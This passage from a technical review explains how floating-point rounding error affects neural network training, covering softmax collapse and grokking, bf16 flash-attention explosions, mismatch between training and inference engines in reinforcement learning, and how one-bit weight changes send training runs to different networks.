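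The experiments on precision are more convincing. The spikes went away when Liu and colleagues subtracted the average gradient from each gradient, which made the gradients add up to zero. Limiting the spread of the logits to 100, so that no exponential could become too small to store, made no difference, which rules out underflow as the cause. They also trained a very narrow network whose loss oscillated early in training and spiked late. In fp64 the oscillations remained but the spikes vanished, so the edge of stability and softmax collapse can both disturb the same run. Curvature is also an unlikely cause of the late spikes because, with cross-entropy, it fades as the margins grow.

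On CIFAR-10, spikes occurred in all 20 runs with four kinds of network, but not in ResNet-18. There r kept falling quickly, and the growth is exponential only when r is fairly steady. Small batches also hide the spikes. With 256 images per batch, about half the examples had collapsed after a million steps, but the other half kept Adam's running averages up to date. The features and logits still grew abnormally fast.

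### 10¹⁰⁰ steps or 500,000

In the division task of Liu and colleagues, test accuracy jumped with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps, although their list of settings gives a total of only 100,000. They contrast this with an estimate that gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with cross-entropy and no weight decay. This suggests that rounding error lets the network generalise in a practical number of steps when it otherwise would not.

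The estimate comes from Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on modular addition from deliberately large starting weights. To follow gradient flow over very long times, they increased the step size as the loss shrank and measured time as the sum of the step sizes. Test accuracy began to rise from about 0% at time 10¹⁰⁰ and reached 100% at 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. With weight decay, the same network grokked after about 10⁷ steps.

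We should expect such times from the maximum-margin theorem, because the direction of the weights improves only with the logarithm of time. The loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, so at time 10¹⁰⁰ it is around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the margin is about 230. The standard formula would have failed long before then, even in fp64. Lyu and Li (2019) had this problem in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, where they tracked margins down to losses of 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Fp64 can't store numbers that small, so they had to rewrite the loss relative to its value in the previous pass.

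However, the comparison with 500,000 steps doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, because the two experiments also used different optimisers, tasks, networks and starting weights. Gradient descent is slow here because its steps shrink along with the gradient. Adam rescales the gradients, so its steps stay close to full size until the gradients fall below ε, and it can increase the margins far faster even in exact arithmetic.

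### The corrected formula

Barron and colleagues did this by rewriting the standard calculation. The gradient for the correct class has two forms that are equal in exact arithmetic:

1/(1 + exp(−m)) − 1 = −exp(−m)/(1 + exp(−m))

Standard software uses the form on the left. It adds a tiny number to 1 and later subtracts the 1, but absorption may already have erased the tiny number. The form on the right keeps exp(−m) in the numerator. Its denominator still rounds to 1, but the resulting relative error is tiny. In fp32 this form stays accurate up to a margin of about 88, where exp(−m) itself becomes too small to store normally.

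The code for the loss leaves the correct class out of the sum of exponentials, which gives s = exp(−m). It then calls log1p, a standard library function that calculates log(1 + s) accurately when s is small. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, this gives a loss of 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ instead of zero. The correct logit enters the formula only through its differences from the other logits, so backpropagation makes its gradient equal to minus the sum of theirs. This method needs no extra precision, and the loss is mathematically unchanged.

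The first published version of the new softmax had a numerical bug of its own. Maaz tested it with a program that generates random inputs and checks that certain gradients add up to zero. When the logits were extremely far apart, the probabilities were right but the gradients came out as "not a number". The same failure would occur in language models, which set some logits to minus infinity so that a word can't draw on later words. The code was taking the logarithm of a sum that could be zero, and Maaz fixed it with log1p. Barron and colleagues attribute the bug to an agent that oversimplified their code for publication, and report that their experiments used a version without the bug.

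The main experiment used a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 31, with half the pairs for training, weight decay, and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. The table gives average results for the two versions of the loss.

| Format used for the loss | Standard formula: test accuracy, final margin | Corrected formula: test accuracy, final margin |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 93.3%, 5.1 | 100.0%, 17.9 |
| fp32 | 94.3%, 13.0 | 100.0%, 17.9 |
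| fp64 | 100.0%, 17.9 | 100.0%, 17.9 |

The corrected formula gives the same result in bf16 as the standard one gives in fp64. With the standard formula in bf16, the margin stalls near the threshold of 5.5. In fp32 it repeatedly reaches 16.6, spikes and falls back. The accuracy gap is modest, at 94% against 100%, and accuracy in the standard runs varied by about 5 points between seeds.

The final margin of 17.9 comes from the optimiser. After memorisation the gradients shrink roughly like exp(−m), and once they are smaller than ε, the constant that prevents division by zero, Adam's steps shrink too. Weight decay keeps pulling the weights back, so the margin settles where the two balance, at about log(1/ε). For ε = 10⁻⁸ that is 18.4, slightly above the fp32 threshold. If ε is 10⁻⁷ or more, the margin settles at 16.1 or less, so training with the standard formula never reaches the threshold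 and doesn't collapse in fp32.

Without weight decay, the difference between the formulas is much larger. Barron and colleagues trained a small network to compute a² + b² modulo 97, with an ε of 10⁻¹⁶. The standard and corrected losses gave nearly the same results until about step 1,250, when test accuracy was 61% and the margin reached 16.6. A spike then cut the standard run's accuracy to 23%, while the corrected run's rose to 85%. On a³ + b, the standard run fell from 60% to 21%.

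These are the cleanest results in this line of work, because both runs minimise the same loss. They also answer a question StableMax left open, by showing that a network can get much further with the ordinary loss, and without weight decay, once the computer calculates that loss accurately. Theorists who describe training in exact arithmetic could not distinguish the run that reached 85% from the one that fell to 23%.

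Barron and colleagues also separate two effects of collapse. Liu and colleagues' repair makes the gradients sum to zero again, which removes the spikes but leaves the correct class's gradient too small. With 31 classes, it is only 1/31 of its proper size. In Barron and colleagues' tests, this repair reached 97.9% accuracy with ε = 10⁻⁸ but only about 49% with smaller values of ε, where the margin has further to grow. The unbalanced sum seems to contribute to the spikes, while the missing gradient holds back generalisation.

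### Do the spikes help or hurt?

Thilak and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay rarely grokked unless the loss spiked, and Liu and colleagues saw test accuracy rise with each spike. In Barron and colleagues' experiments, however, spikes slowed grokking in one task and wrecked the network in two others.

Barron and colleagues attribute the difference to how each set-up controls the size of the weights. Some networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the features to a standard size before the output layer. Scaling up the weights before that point doesn't change the logits, but a step of a given length then turns the weights by a smaller angle. A spike makes those weights larger, so it acts like a smaller step size, which often helps late in training. If weight decay already controls the weights, the spike only interrupts progress, and if the network has neither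 weight decay nor normalisation, nothing limits the damage.

That can't be the whole answer, because Liu and colleagues report that they turned layer normalisation off in their main experiments on division, and spikes there still came with better test accuracy. A simpler account that also covers these cases, suggested by Prieto and colleagues, is that a spike can rescue a network from full collapse. Once every training example has collapsed, the correct classes have no gradient and useful learning practically stops. A spike pushes the margins back below the threshold, so the gradients return and the network can improve until it collapses again. A run with spikes therefore does better than one that stays collapsed, but worse than one whose gradients never vanish, because it keeps losing progress.

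On this account, the rounding error causes both the halt and the crude escape from it. This would be easy to test by training on division without weight decay, once with the standard loss and once with the corrected one. If the corrected run groks sooner and without spikes, the spikes weren't necessary. Barron and colleagues' four benchmark tasks don't include division, the case in which spikes look most helpful, so the question is still open.

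### Two networks that already agree

Barron and colleagues corrected a second error, in distillation, which trains a student network to match a teacher's probabilities. The gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so it should be zero when the two networks are identical. But standard software calculates the two probabilities by slightly different sequences of operations, which round differently, so a small gradient remains even when the logits match exactly.

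In one experiment, a student started with the same weights as a teacher that was 100% accurate on addition modulo 53, and was then trained with Adam for 2,000 steps. Because the student already matched the teacher, training should not have changed it. With the loss in bf16, however, rounding left gradients of around 10⁻³, which Adam turned into steps large enough to move the student away from the teacher and lower its test accuracy. In fp32 the gradients were about 10⁻⁸ and the student drifted only slightly. The corrected loss is computed from the differences between the student's and the teacher's logits, so the gradient was exactly zero and the student did not change.

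### More precision, larger logits

Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained for a long time on clean data, where they can become almost perfectly confident. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. But language models do reach them for some words. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 110 million weights on web text, using bf16 for most of the calculation and fp32 for the loss. Roughly 4,000 of the about 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Many were parts of stock phrases, such as "org" in "example.org".

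Calculating the loss more precisely made the logits in language models grow faster. After 100,000 steps, the average logit was 183 with the loss in fp32 and 498 with the loss in fp64. If collapse were the main reason that logits grow in these models, the extra precision should have slowed their growth.

Liu and colleagues think the reason is that some words are far more common than others. In their image and arithmetic tasks, the classes were about equally frequent, so W̄ stayed near zero until softmax collapse pushed it away. In a language model, the output vectors lean towards common words from the start. W̄ is therefore large even without rounding error, and the features and output vectors reinforce each other in the same direction, which makes the logits grow. Softmax collapse pushes W̄ and the features in opposite directions, so in fp32 it partly cancels this growth. When Liu and colleagues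 removed W̄ from the last layer, the logits became stable.

The explanation fits their mathematics, but it is a hypothesis about one model. Larger logits are also not necessarily worse. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic an average of 498 is as good as an average of 183. But neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1 apart near 183 and 2 apart near 498, so if a model stores its logits in bf16, the more precise loss could leave it with coarser outputs.

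## Rounding in the training of language models

Low-precision arithmetic works well for most of the training of large language models. Developers usually do the big matrix multiplications in bf16 and keep the running sums and the master copy of the weights in fp32. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models are trained on trillions of tokens with matrix products in bf16 or in fp8, a family of 8-bit formats with three or four significant bits. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek-V3 as the first reported success with fp8 on an industrial scale. Rounding changes nearly every number in such a run, but the model still turns out well because most of the errors cancel, and training fails in the few places where they don't.

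### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose every step of a calculation makes an error of one unit, up or down with equal odds. After T steps, the total error is typically about √T units. If 51% of the errors go up and 49% go down, each step also adds 0.02 units on average, so this bias contributes 0.02T units.

| Steps | Typical total without a lean | Added by a 51–49 lean |
|---|---|---|
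| 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

A lean that nobody could detect over 100 steps dominates after a million.

Gradient descent often does better than the middle column because the loss pulls the weights back, shrinking earlier errors. Regis and Chewi modelled rounding as independent noise and found that, in steep directions, it only stops the gradient from falling below a small floor. Switching to fp64 lowered that floor by several orders of magnitude. Rounding is dangerous when its errors are biased in a direction where the loss pulls the weights back weakly or not at all.

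Round-to-nearest is unbiased if the exact results are spread evenly between neighbouring representable numbers, but it can be biased if they follow a pattern. Stochastic rounding is unbiased for every number, so researchers can treat its accumulated errors as a sum of random terms with mean zero, as *Stochastic Rounding Increases Small Singular Values* (2026) notes.

### An explosion in layer 2

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The inner product of a token's query with an earlier token's key gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Each layer has several "heads" that do this in parallel. A text of N tokens needs an N × N table of weights. Flash attention computes the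 same result block by block without storing the table, so its memory use grows with N instead of N².

For more than two years, people who trained the small language model GPT-2 with flash attention in bf16 had reported that the loss could explode after several thousand steps. Qiu and Yao (2025) traced the cause in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*. They recorded the order of the data in a run that failed and replayed it in every test, so differences in the data couldn't affect the comparison.

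Processing the text as a single block didn't prevent the explosion, so the block-by-block method wasn't the cause. Using flash attention only in layer 2 still caused the explosion, and switching only that layer to standard attention prevented it. Computing the outputs of just six of that layer's twelve heads in fp32 was also enough to prevent it.

The output matters because flash attention reuses it to compute gradients. Leaving out a constant scale, the gradient of a token's score for an earlier token j is

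p_j (a_j − δ)

where p_j is the attention weight, a_j is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight's value enters the output, and δ is the weighted average of all the a's. Flash attention saves work by computing δ as the inner product of the output and the output's gradient. In exact arithmetic the two calculations agree. In bf16, rounding errors in the output carry over into δ, and computing δ from the a's instead stopped the explosion.

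If δ is too large by e for some token, the gradient of that token's query is off by e times the weighted average of the keys. The error in the gradient of the weights that produce the queries is then, up to sign and scale, a sum over tokens:

Σ e × (average key) × (the token's input)ᵀ

Each term is a matrix of rank one. The errors would do little harm if these matrices pointed in unrelated directions or if e were positive as often as negative. Qiu and Yao found that the matrices looked alike across tokens and training steps, and that the sum of the e's was consistently positive over 100 steps shortly before the explosion. The errors therefore added up in one direction. The weights grew in that direction, which made the numbers passing through the layer grow too, and the loss exploded.

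### Why the errors leaned

Like the softmax in the loss, the softmax in attention first subtracts the largest score, so the largest exponential is exactly 1. In bf16, two scores can tie for the largest, and both then get a weight of exactly 1 before the final division makes the weights add up to 1. The sum for each output feature then includes two stored values at full size, plus small contributions from the other tokens. In the feature that Qiu and Yao examined, most of the values were negative.

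Between −2 and −4, bf16 numbers are 1/64 apart. The sum of two of them lies between −4 and −8, where the spacing is 1/32, so about half of these sums fall exactly midway between two representable numbers. On their own, these ties would round up and down about equally often. But the small contributions are usually negative too, so they push the sum just past the midpoint, and it rounds to the more negative neighbour.

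In Qiu and Yao's worked example, the exact sum is −4.70399, just past −4.703125, the midpoint between two neighboring representable numbers. It therefore rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. If the two large values had added up to a representable number, rounding would have removed only the small contributions, and the error would have been about +0.0009. When both cases are equally common, the average error is about −0.007.

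The gradient of the output was also negative in these features, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so δ came out too large. Qiu and Yao observed that the signs agreed but didn't derive this, so the evidence for this step of the explanation is measurements from one model.

The repair works because subtracting any constant from all the scores leaves the softmax unchanged. If the largest score is tied, the new code subtracts twice that score when it is positive and nothing when it is negative. No weight is then exactly 1, so the products have varied final digits and the errors cancel again. A small fixed constant wouldn't work, because the largest weights would all round in the same direction, introducing a new bias.

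With this change, GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion using either of two optimisers, and a larger version did so for 100,000 steps. The old and new programs would compute the same thing in exact arithmetic, so the result is strong evidence that rounding caused the failure.

### A quieter failure with the same ingredients

The repair did not work in a newer setup. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 450 million weights on 50 billion tokens, using a later version, FlashAttention-3. The run seemed normal for 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 above that of a matched run with fp32 attention. Nothing overflowed, and the software reported no error. When Chen and colleagues froze the model and recomputed the attention gradients of just two layers in fp32, the model's total gradient shrank by a factor of more than 100, which showed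 that nearly all of it had been rounding error.

An error in the saved output was again part of the cause, this time introduced by a step that merges a multiplication with a subtraction. Correcting that step prevented the explosion, but the query gradients in the two affected layers were still typically off by 219% of their true size.

The remaining error arises one step later. In exact arithmetic, the score gradients of a token add up to zero, so the query gradient depends only on how the keys differ from one another. FlashAttention-3 rounds each score gradient to bf16, which leaves a small nonzero sum and adds a multiple of the average key to the result. In Chen and colleagues' example, four keys all have 65,536 as their first coordinate, and the score gradients are about 1.0029, −1, −0.0029 and 0. The first rounds to 1. After a scaling factor of 1/8, the first coordinate of the query gradient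 comes out as −24 instead of 0. (Softmax collapse breaks a similar zero sum in the last layer of a classifier.)

Chen and colleagues restored the zero sum by subtracting a small multiple of the attention weights. Their run reached the same final loss as the run with fp32 attention. Each step took 4.7% longer than with ordinary FlashAttention-3, whereas an optimised fp32 version took 33.4% longer. Training with Qiu and Yao's released code stalled within the first few billion tokens, because the code's shift of the attention scores made weights too small to store. If the largest score is 100, for example, subtracting 200 leaves a top weight of exp(−100), which bf16 rounds to zero. Qiu and Yao had warned that their repair was specific to the error they found.

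In the run with only the first correction, rounding led training to a very different network from the one trained with fp32 attention, though with almost the same loss. The run's final loss was 0.01 to 0.02 higher, and its loss curve looked stable. But after 33.6 billion tokens, typical attention scores in the affected layers were around 40,000 to 50,000, while those in the fp32 run were below 10.

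### The same weights in two engines

Reinforcement learning often follows this first stage of training. The model writes answers to problems, such as mathematics problems, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. Writing the answers takes much of the time, so developers generate them with fast software called an inference engine and compute gradients with separate software called a training engine. Both engines use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round in different places, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

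Let π(y) be the probability of an answer y in the training engine and μ(y) its probability in the inference engine. If R(y) is the reward, the correct update averages

R(y) · ∇ log π(y)

over answers drawn from π. In practice the answers come from μ, so the model learns from behaviour that the training engine would not have produced in the same proportions.

The differences are small for each token but accumulate over a long answer. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) measured the average of log μ − log π for a model with 1.5 billion weights and found about 0.00065 per token. The answers averaged about 5,600 tokens, so the difference adds up to about 3.65 per answer. In the geometric average, an answer was about 39 times as probable in the engine that wrote it as in the engine that learned from it. The average difference would be positive even if the errors in the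 logits were unbiased, because an engine more often picks tokens to which it gives too high a probability.

The textbook correction, importance sampling, multiplies each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y). This gives the right update on average, but a few enormous ratios can dominate it. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which ones are used. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the odds that the two engines gave to each sampled token in one such model. The ratio of the odds averaged about 7, while its square averaged 9.2 million. Developers therefore cap the correction or discard extreme cases, which brings back some of the bias.

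### Three more bits

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tried the simpler remedy of running both engines in fp16 instead of bf16. Both formats take 16 bits, but fp16 has three more significant bits, so its numbers are eight times closer together. Its range is smaller, with a largest number of about 65,500 compared with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for bf16. Small gradients can round to zero in fp16, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor and divides the gradients by it afterwards. Over whole answers, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller in fp16 than in bf16.

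To test the effect on training, Qi and colleagues chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model already solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts. A sound training method should eventually raise the model's accuracy on these problems to nearly 100%. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different training framework.

| Correction for the mismatch | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
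|---|---|---|---|
| none | bf16 | 73%, 84% | collapsed |
| capped ratio for each token | bf16 | 82%, 88% | collapsed |
| ratio for the whole answer, extreme cases dropped | bf16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| plain importance sampling | fp16 | 99% | stable |

After reinforcement learning, the model trained with the best bf16 method scored 34% on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the one trained in fp16 scored 39%. The format had made little difference before this training, when the starting model, allowed long answers, scored 29.9% in bf16, 30.9% in fp16 and 28.4% in fp32. The harm from rounding came through the training updates.

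The advantage of fp16 also appeared in a model with 14 billion weights, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, and a model from another family. Qi and colleagues don't claim that fp16 is always best, and expect that very large models might exceed its range.

They call floating-point precision the root cause of the mismatch. Other experiments suggest that agreement between the generation and training engines matters more than precision. Qiu and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, generated answers in fp8, which made generation up to 44% faster. For a model with 8 billion weights, training in bf16 with a capped correction performed about as well as an all-bf16 run, while leaving out the correction lowered accuracy. For a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, combining fp8 generation with bf16 training crashed around step 700, even with the correction. When they moved training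 to the less precise fp8 as well, the run stayed close to the all-bf16 run because training matched generation more closely.

That run used a wide-range fp8 format for the gradients. With a format whose largest value is 448 instead of 57,344, training collapsed after about 500 steps because large gradients overflowed. DeepSeek-V3 had used the narrower format throughout its first stage of training, so a format that works in that stage can still fail in reinforcement learning.

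### Agreeing on where to round

Two engines that store results in bf16 can still round at different points. If the software performs one operation at a time, it rounds after each. A compiler can merge several operations, keep the intermediate results in fp32 and round only at the end. For example, 1 + 0.003 − 1 gives 0 in bf16 if every operation is rounded, but about 0.003 if only the final result is.

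Ke and colleagues tested all four combinations of compiled and uncompiled inference and training engines. Training was stable when both engines were compiled and when neither was, but collapsed when only one was. The uncompiled pair rounds more often than any other combination, so extra precision can't explain its stability. The software they used usually defaults to a compiled inference engine and an uncompiled training engine, one of the combinations that collapsed.

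They then found three places where compilation moves the rounding: the rotation that encodes each token's position in its query and key (RoPE), the activation function, and the addition and rescaling between layers. They changed the training engine to keep fp32 inside these operations, as the compiled inference engine does. Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights collapsed under the default settings but not after the change. Changing the rotation alone was enough to prevent collapse in every run, and it added only 0.9% to 2.0% to the training computation time.

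That change reduced the average mismatch per token by only 22.1%, 8.9% and 3.4% in three models that Ke and colleagues measured, so the average mismatch is a poor guide to whether training will collapse. Extra precision can even increase the mismatch. In the 8-billion-weight model, using fp32 only in the activation function raised it by about 11%.

In most parts of the network, the exact results are spread almost evenly between neighbouring bf16 numbers, which round-to-nearest needs to avoid rounding bias. At the three places where compilation moves the rounding, they follow clear patterns, like the sums in flash attention that often landed on a midpoint. Rounding bias could therefore make these places dangerous, but Ke and colleagues didn't measure it, and the strongest pattern was in the additions between layers, not in the rotation. Stochastic rounding in the rotation would be a useful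 test because it would remove any bias but leave the disagreement. The evidence is also limited to four models from the Qwen family and two training sets of mathematics problems.

### What theorems about rounded weights cover

Shin and Park found a worst case for gradient descent on a coarse grid of weights, in which one extra example pushes every later update across a rounding threshold. They also show that random sampling of the data weakens this effect. Two runs whose data differ in one example usually draw the same example at each step, so the differing example seldom pushes them apart.

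For a single weight, this brings their bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss on new examples back to order T/n for T steps on n examples, as in exact arithmetic. With two or more weights, the bound can grow like T²/n when there are fewer steps than examples. Once the two runs separate, rounding can keep pushing them apart, even on a convex loss where exact steps would never increase the distance between them.

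Stochastic rounding removes the threshold, and its errors average to zero, but it adds noise that grows with the number of weights. Suppose the grid points are 1 apart, and two networks have a million weights each. The first network's weights are all on grid points, and each of the second's is 0.0001 larger, so the distance between the networks is 0.1. Stochastic rounding moves about 100 of the second network's weights up to the next grid point and the rest back down, which increases the distance to about 10. Round-to-nearest would have made the networks identical. Shin and Park prove that, in the worst case, the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data after even one step with stochastic rounding can grow at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of weights.

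These results are hard to apply to language models. The theorems assume convex losses and an evenly spaced grid, but floating-point numbers get further apart as they grow, and most large training runs keep an fp32 master copy of the weights, whose grid is very fine. Shin and Park also assume exact gradients, with rounding only in the update. In flash attention the error arises in the gradient calculation, and in reinforcement learning it also changes which answers the gradient is calculated from, so the theory covers neither failure.

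## Changing one bit of one weight

The rounding errors that ruin a language model's training add up because they are biased in one direction. Unbiased rounding errors usually don't affect a model's accuracy, but they can still change which network training produces. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained copies of an image classifier that initially differed only in the last bit of one weight. Any two of the trained networks disagreed on about a tenth of the test images.

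### One source of randomness at a time

An ordinary training run involves several random choices: the starting weights, the order of the examples, and the crops and flips used to vary the images. The GPU's software can add more randomness because it may sum numbers in a different order each time. Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness at a time and held the others fixed. For each source, they trained 100 copies of the 14-layer network ResNet-14 for 500 passes through CIFAR-10.

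In the one-bit test, the only difference between runs was a change to one randomly chosen weight, which was moved to the next fp32 number up or down, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

| What differed between the runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two networks disagree | Accuracy gained by averaging two networks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
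| Order of the examples | 0.25 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Crops and flips | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% | 1.82 |

Changing one bit produces about as much variation as using a new set of starting weights. The other rows look alike because any source of randomness that changes the weights at all causes at least this much variation.

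The networks are about 90% accurate, and their accuracy barely varies between runs. Two of the one-bit networks give different answers on about 1,060 of the 10,000 test images, but their numbers of correct answers typically differ by only about 30. Tossing a coin to decide which network is right on each image they disagree on would give a difference close to that. The networks still compute different things, since averaging the outputs of two networks corrects many of their mistakes.

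The result also held on ImageNet, where one-bit changes led to 20.6% disagreement and all the sources together led to 20.7%. For a small language model, the figures were 17.7% and 17.4%. On the much easier MNIST digits, one-bit changes led to only about half as much disagreement as all the sources together (0.30% against 0.56%).

### How a tiny difference grows

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the difference between two runs by 1 − ηs, where s is the local curvature, just as it does the distance to a minimiser. The difference therefore cannot grow if the loss is convex and the steps are small enough. In a deep network, the curvature can be negative in some directions and above 2/η in others, and the difference grows in those directions. If it grew by a factor of 1.1 per step, a difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would become ten million times larger in about 170 steps, less than two passes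 through CIFAR-10 at the batch size Summers and Dinneen used.

The measurements fit this explanation. In one pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one pass, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, but both ended near 90%. Linear classifiers, whose loss is convex, made identical test predictions across 100 runs with one-bit changes. With a single fully connected hidden layer, the disagreement between runs was 23.4%.

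### Four ways to compare two networks

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when during training a small change can still lead to a different solution. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and added a small perturbation to the copy's weights. They then trained both networks to the end with the same data in the same order and fully repeatable arithmetic. Without a perturbation, the two networks ended up identical.

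The simplest measure of the difference between the two networks is the distance between their weights. This distance doesn't show whether the networks compute different things, or whether they lie in the same valley of the loss.

The loss barrier addresses the second of these. Draw a straight line between the two settings of the weights, A and B, and measure how far the loss rises above a straight line between its values at the two ends:

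barrier = largest value of L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B), for α between 0 and 1.

A barrier of zero suggests that the two networks lie in the same basin. In that case, averaging their weights gives another network with a low loss.

A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute exactly the same function. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU neurons can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. The first neuron has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1. Swapping the neurons leaves the function unchanged, but halfway between the original and swapped networks every weight is zero, so the output is 0 for every input.

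Kwok and colleagues therefore also measured the barrier after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. A layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings, so they used an approximate search for the ordering that minimizes the distance between the two networks' weights.

The last measure compares the outputs of each network's last block of layers on the same 1,000 inputs. It calculates how similar each network's outputs are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two sets of similarities. The result is an angle, from 0 when the patterns of similarity match perfectly to π/2 when they have nothing in common. The order of the neurons doesn't affect it.

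### The first few hundred steps

Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a slightly deeper network, on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, perturbing the weights by 0.01% of their size reliably produced a large barrier, and so did changing a single weight by a comparably small amount. After 125 steps, or 0.5% of training, the same perturbations produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only perturbations as large as 10% of the starting weights produced any barrier.

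Matching the neurons did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues think it unlikely that the matching method missed a better ordering, because it does lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights. The networks' internal activity also differed more after earlier and larger perturbations. Both results suggest that the runs learned different functions rather than the same function with its neurons shuffled.

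In the experiments, neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over the whole run, and their growth was nearly the same for every size of perturbation. A fixed growth factor per step doesn't fully describe this, because it would make a perturbation ten times larger end ten times farther away. Fast growth near the start, followed by saturation, might explain the results, but Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

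Wider, shallower networks were more stable, and so were networks trained with a step size that rose more slowly at the start of training. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the barriers at the start. The evidence on batch size and weight decay is less clear because the main text and the appendix describe their effects in opposite ways.

Summers and Dinneen had seen sensitivity fade much more slowly. When they trained 100 copies identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and then let the random choices differ, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. The two findings are compatible because the random choices in Summers and Dinneen's runs kept differing until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed each run once. Also, two networks with no barrier between them can still give different answers on individual images.

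### Fine-tuning and language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on a new task, and its starting point is usually much more stable than random weights. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a network on CIFAR-10 after training it on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Perturbations of 0.001% and 1% at the start of fine-tuning left the final networks almost equally far apart, at distances of 39.4 and 40.4. The barrier was 0.00 in both cases, so the runs separated but stayed in the same basin.

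Longer pre-training doesn't always make a model more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT from three stages of its pre-training, and the longest-trained version had the largest barriers on two of five tasks. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, and found that it was less stable after more pre-training. They speculate that a model can fit its pre-training data so closely that it becomes brittle.

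Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, compared language models' outputs instead of measuring barriers, and found that the models were still highly sensitive to small weight changes well into training. They trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At step 2,000 they copied it, perturbed the copy's weights by a nominal 10⁻⁵, and trained both versions on the same data. After 200 more steps, the two models had nearly equal losses, but they disagreed on the most likely next token 35.7% of the time, and only 0.8% of the texts they generated were identical.

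At many positions in a text, the most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. A small shift in these probabilities can change which token ranks first while barely affecting the average loss. In generated text the effect compounds, because each later token depends on the earlier ones.

When Liu, Xie and colleagues made the same change at step 4,000 instead, the disagreement stayed at 1% to 1.5% even after 1,000 steps. In an extensively trained model with 1.5 billion weights, it was about 2.3%. They describe windows of sensitivity during training and designed a score to find them. But across ten checkpoints, step size alone had a correlation of 0.984 with the distance between the two runs' updates, compared with 0.640 for the score. The sensitive windows may simply be the periods when training takes large steps.

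Perturbing only Adam's running averages had about the same effect as perturbing the weights. Two checkpoints with identical weights can therefore become different models after further training.

### Why more digits may not help

More precise arithmetic keeps small updates from vanishing and postpones softmax collapse. It may do little for run-to-run variation. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, measured how often two runs end in different places when their starting weights differ by at most ε. They fitted the rule

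f(ε) ∝ ε^φ.

With φ = 1, starting points ten times closer together would split a tenth as often. In a toy network with four weights, Ly and Gong found φ ≈ 0.08, so the starting points would have to be about 5,800 times closer to halve the risk. In a 12-layer image classifier, φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude. Changing the last bit sent 47.7% of pairs to different destinations. Ly and Gong counted destinations as different if different neurons in the last hidden layer had shrunk to nothing. The functions differed much less, giving different predictions on about 2.9% of the images.

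They propose that the basins are riddled, meaning that any starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. In their numerical tests, the toy network meets the known conditions for riddled basins. For deep networks they call riddling a candidate explanation, which is fair because no experiment on a computer can examine differences smaller than the last bit. Their main example used training data with half the labels corrupted, but they report similar behaviour without the corruption.

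Ly and Gong got the same exponent on an ordinary processor with fully repeatable arithmetic, so accumulated random error isn't the cause. Repeating every bit, as Donaghy and colleagues did for OPEN-1B, reproduces a network exactly, but coming very close may be hardly better than starting from a new seed.

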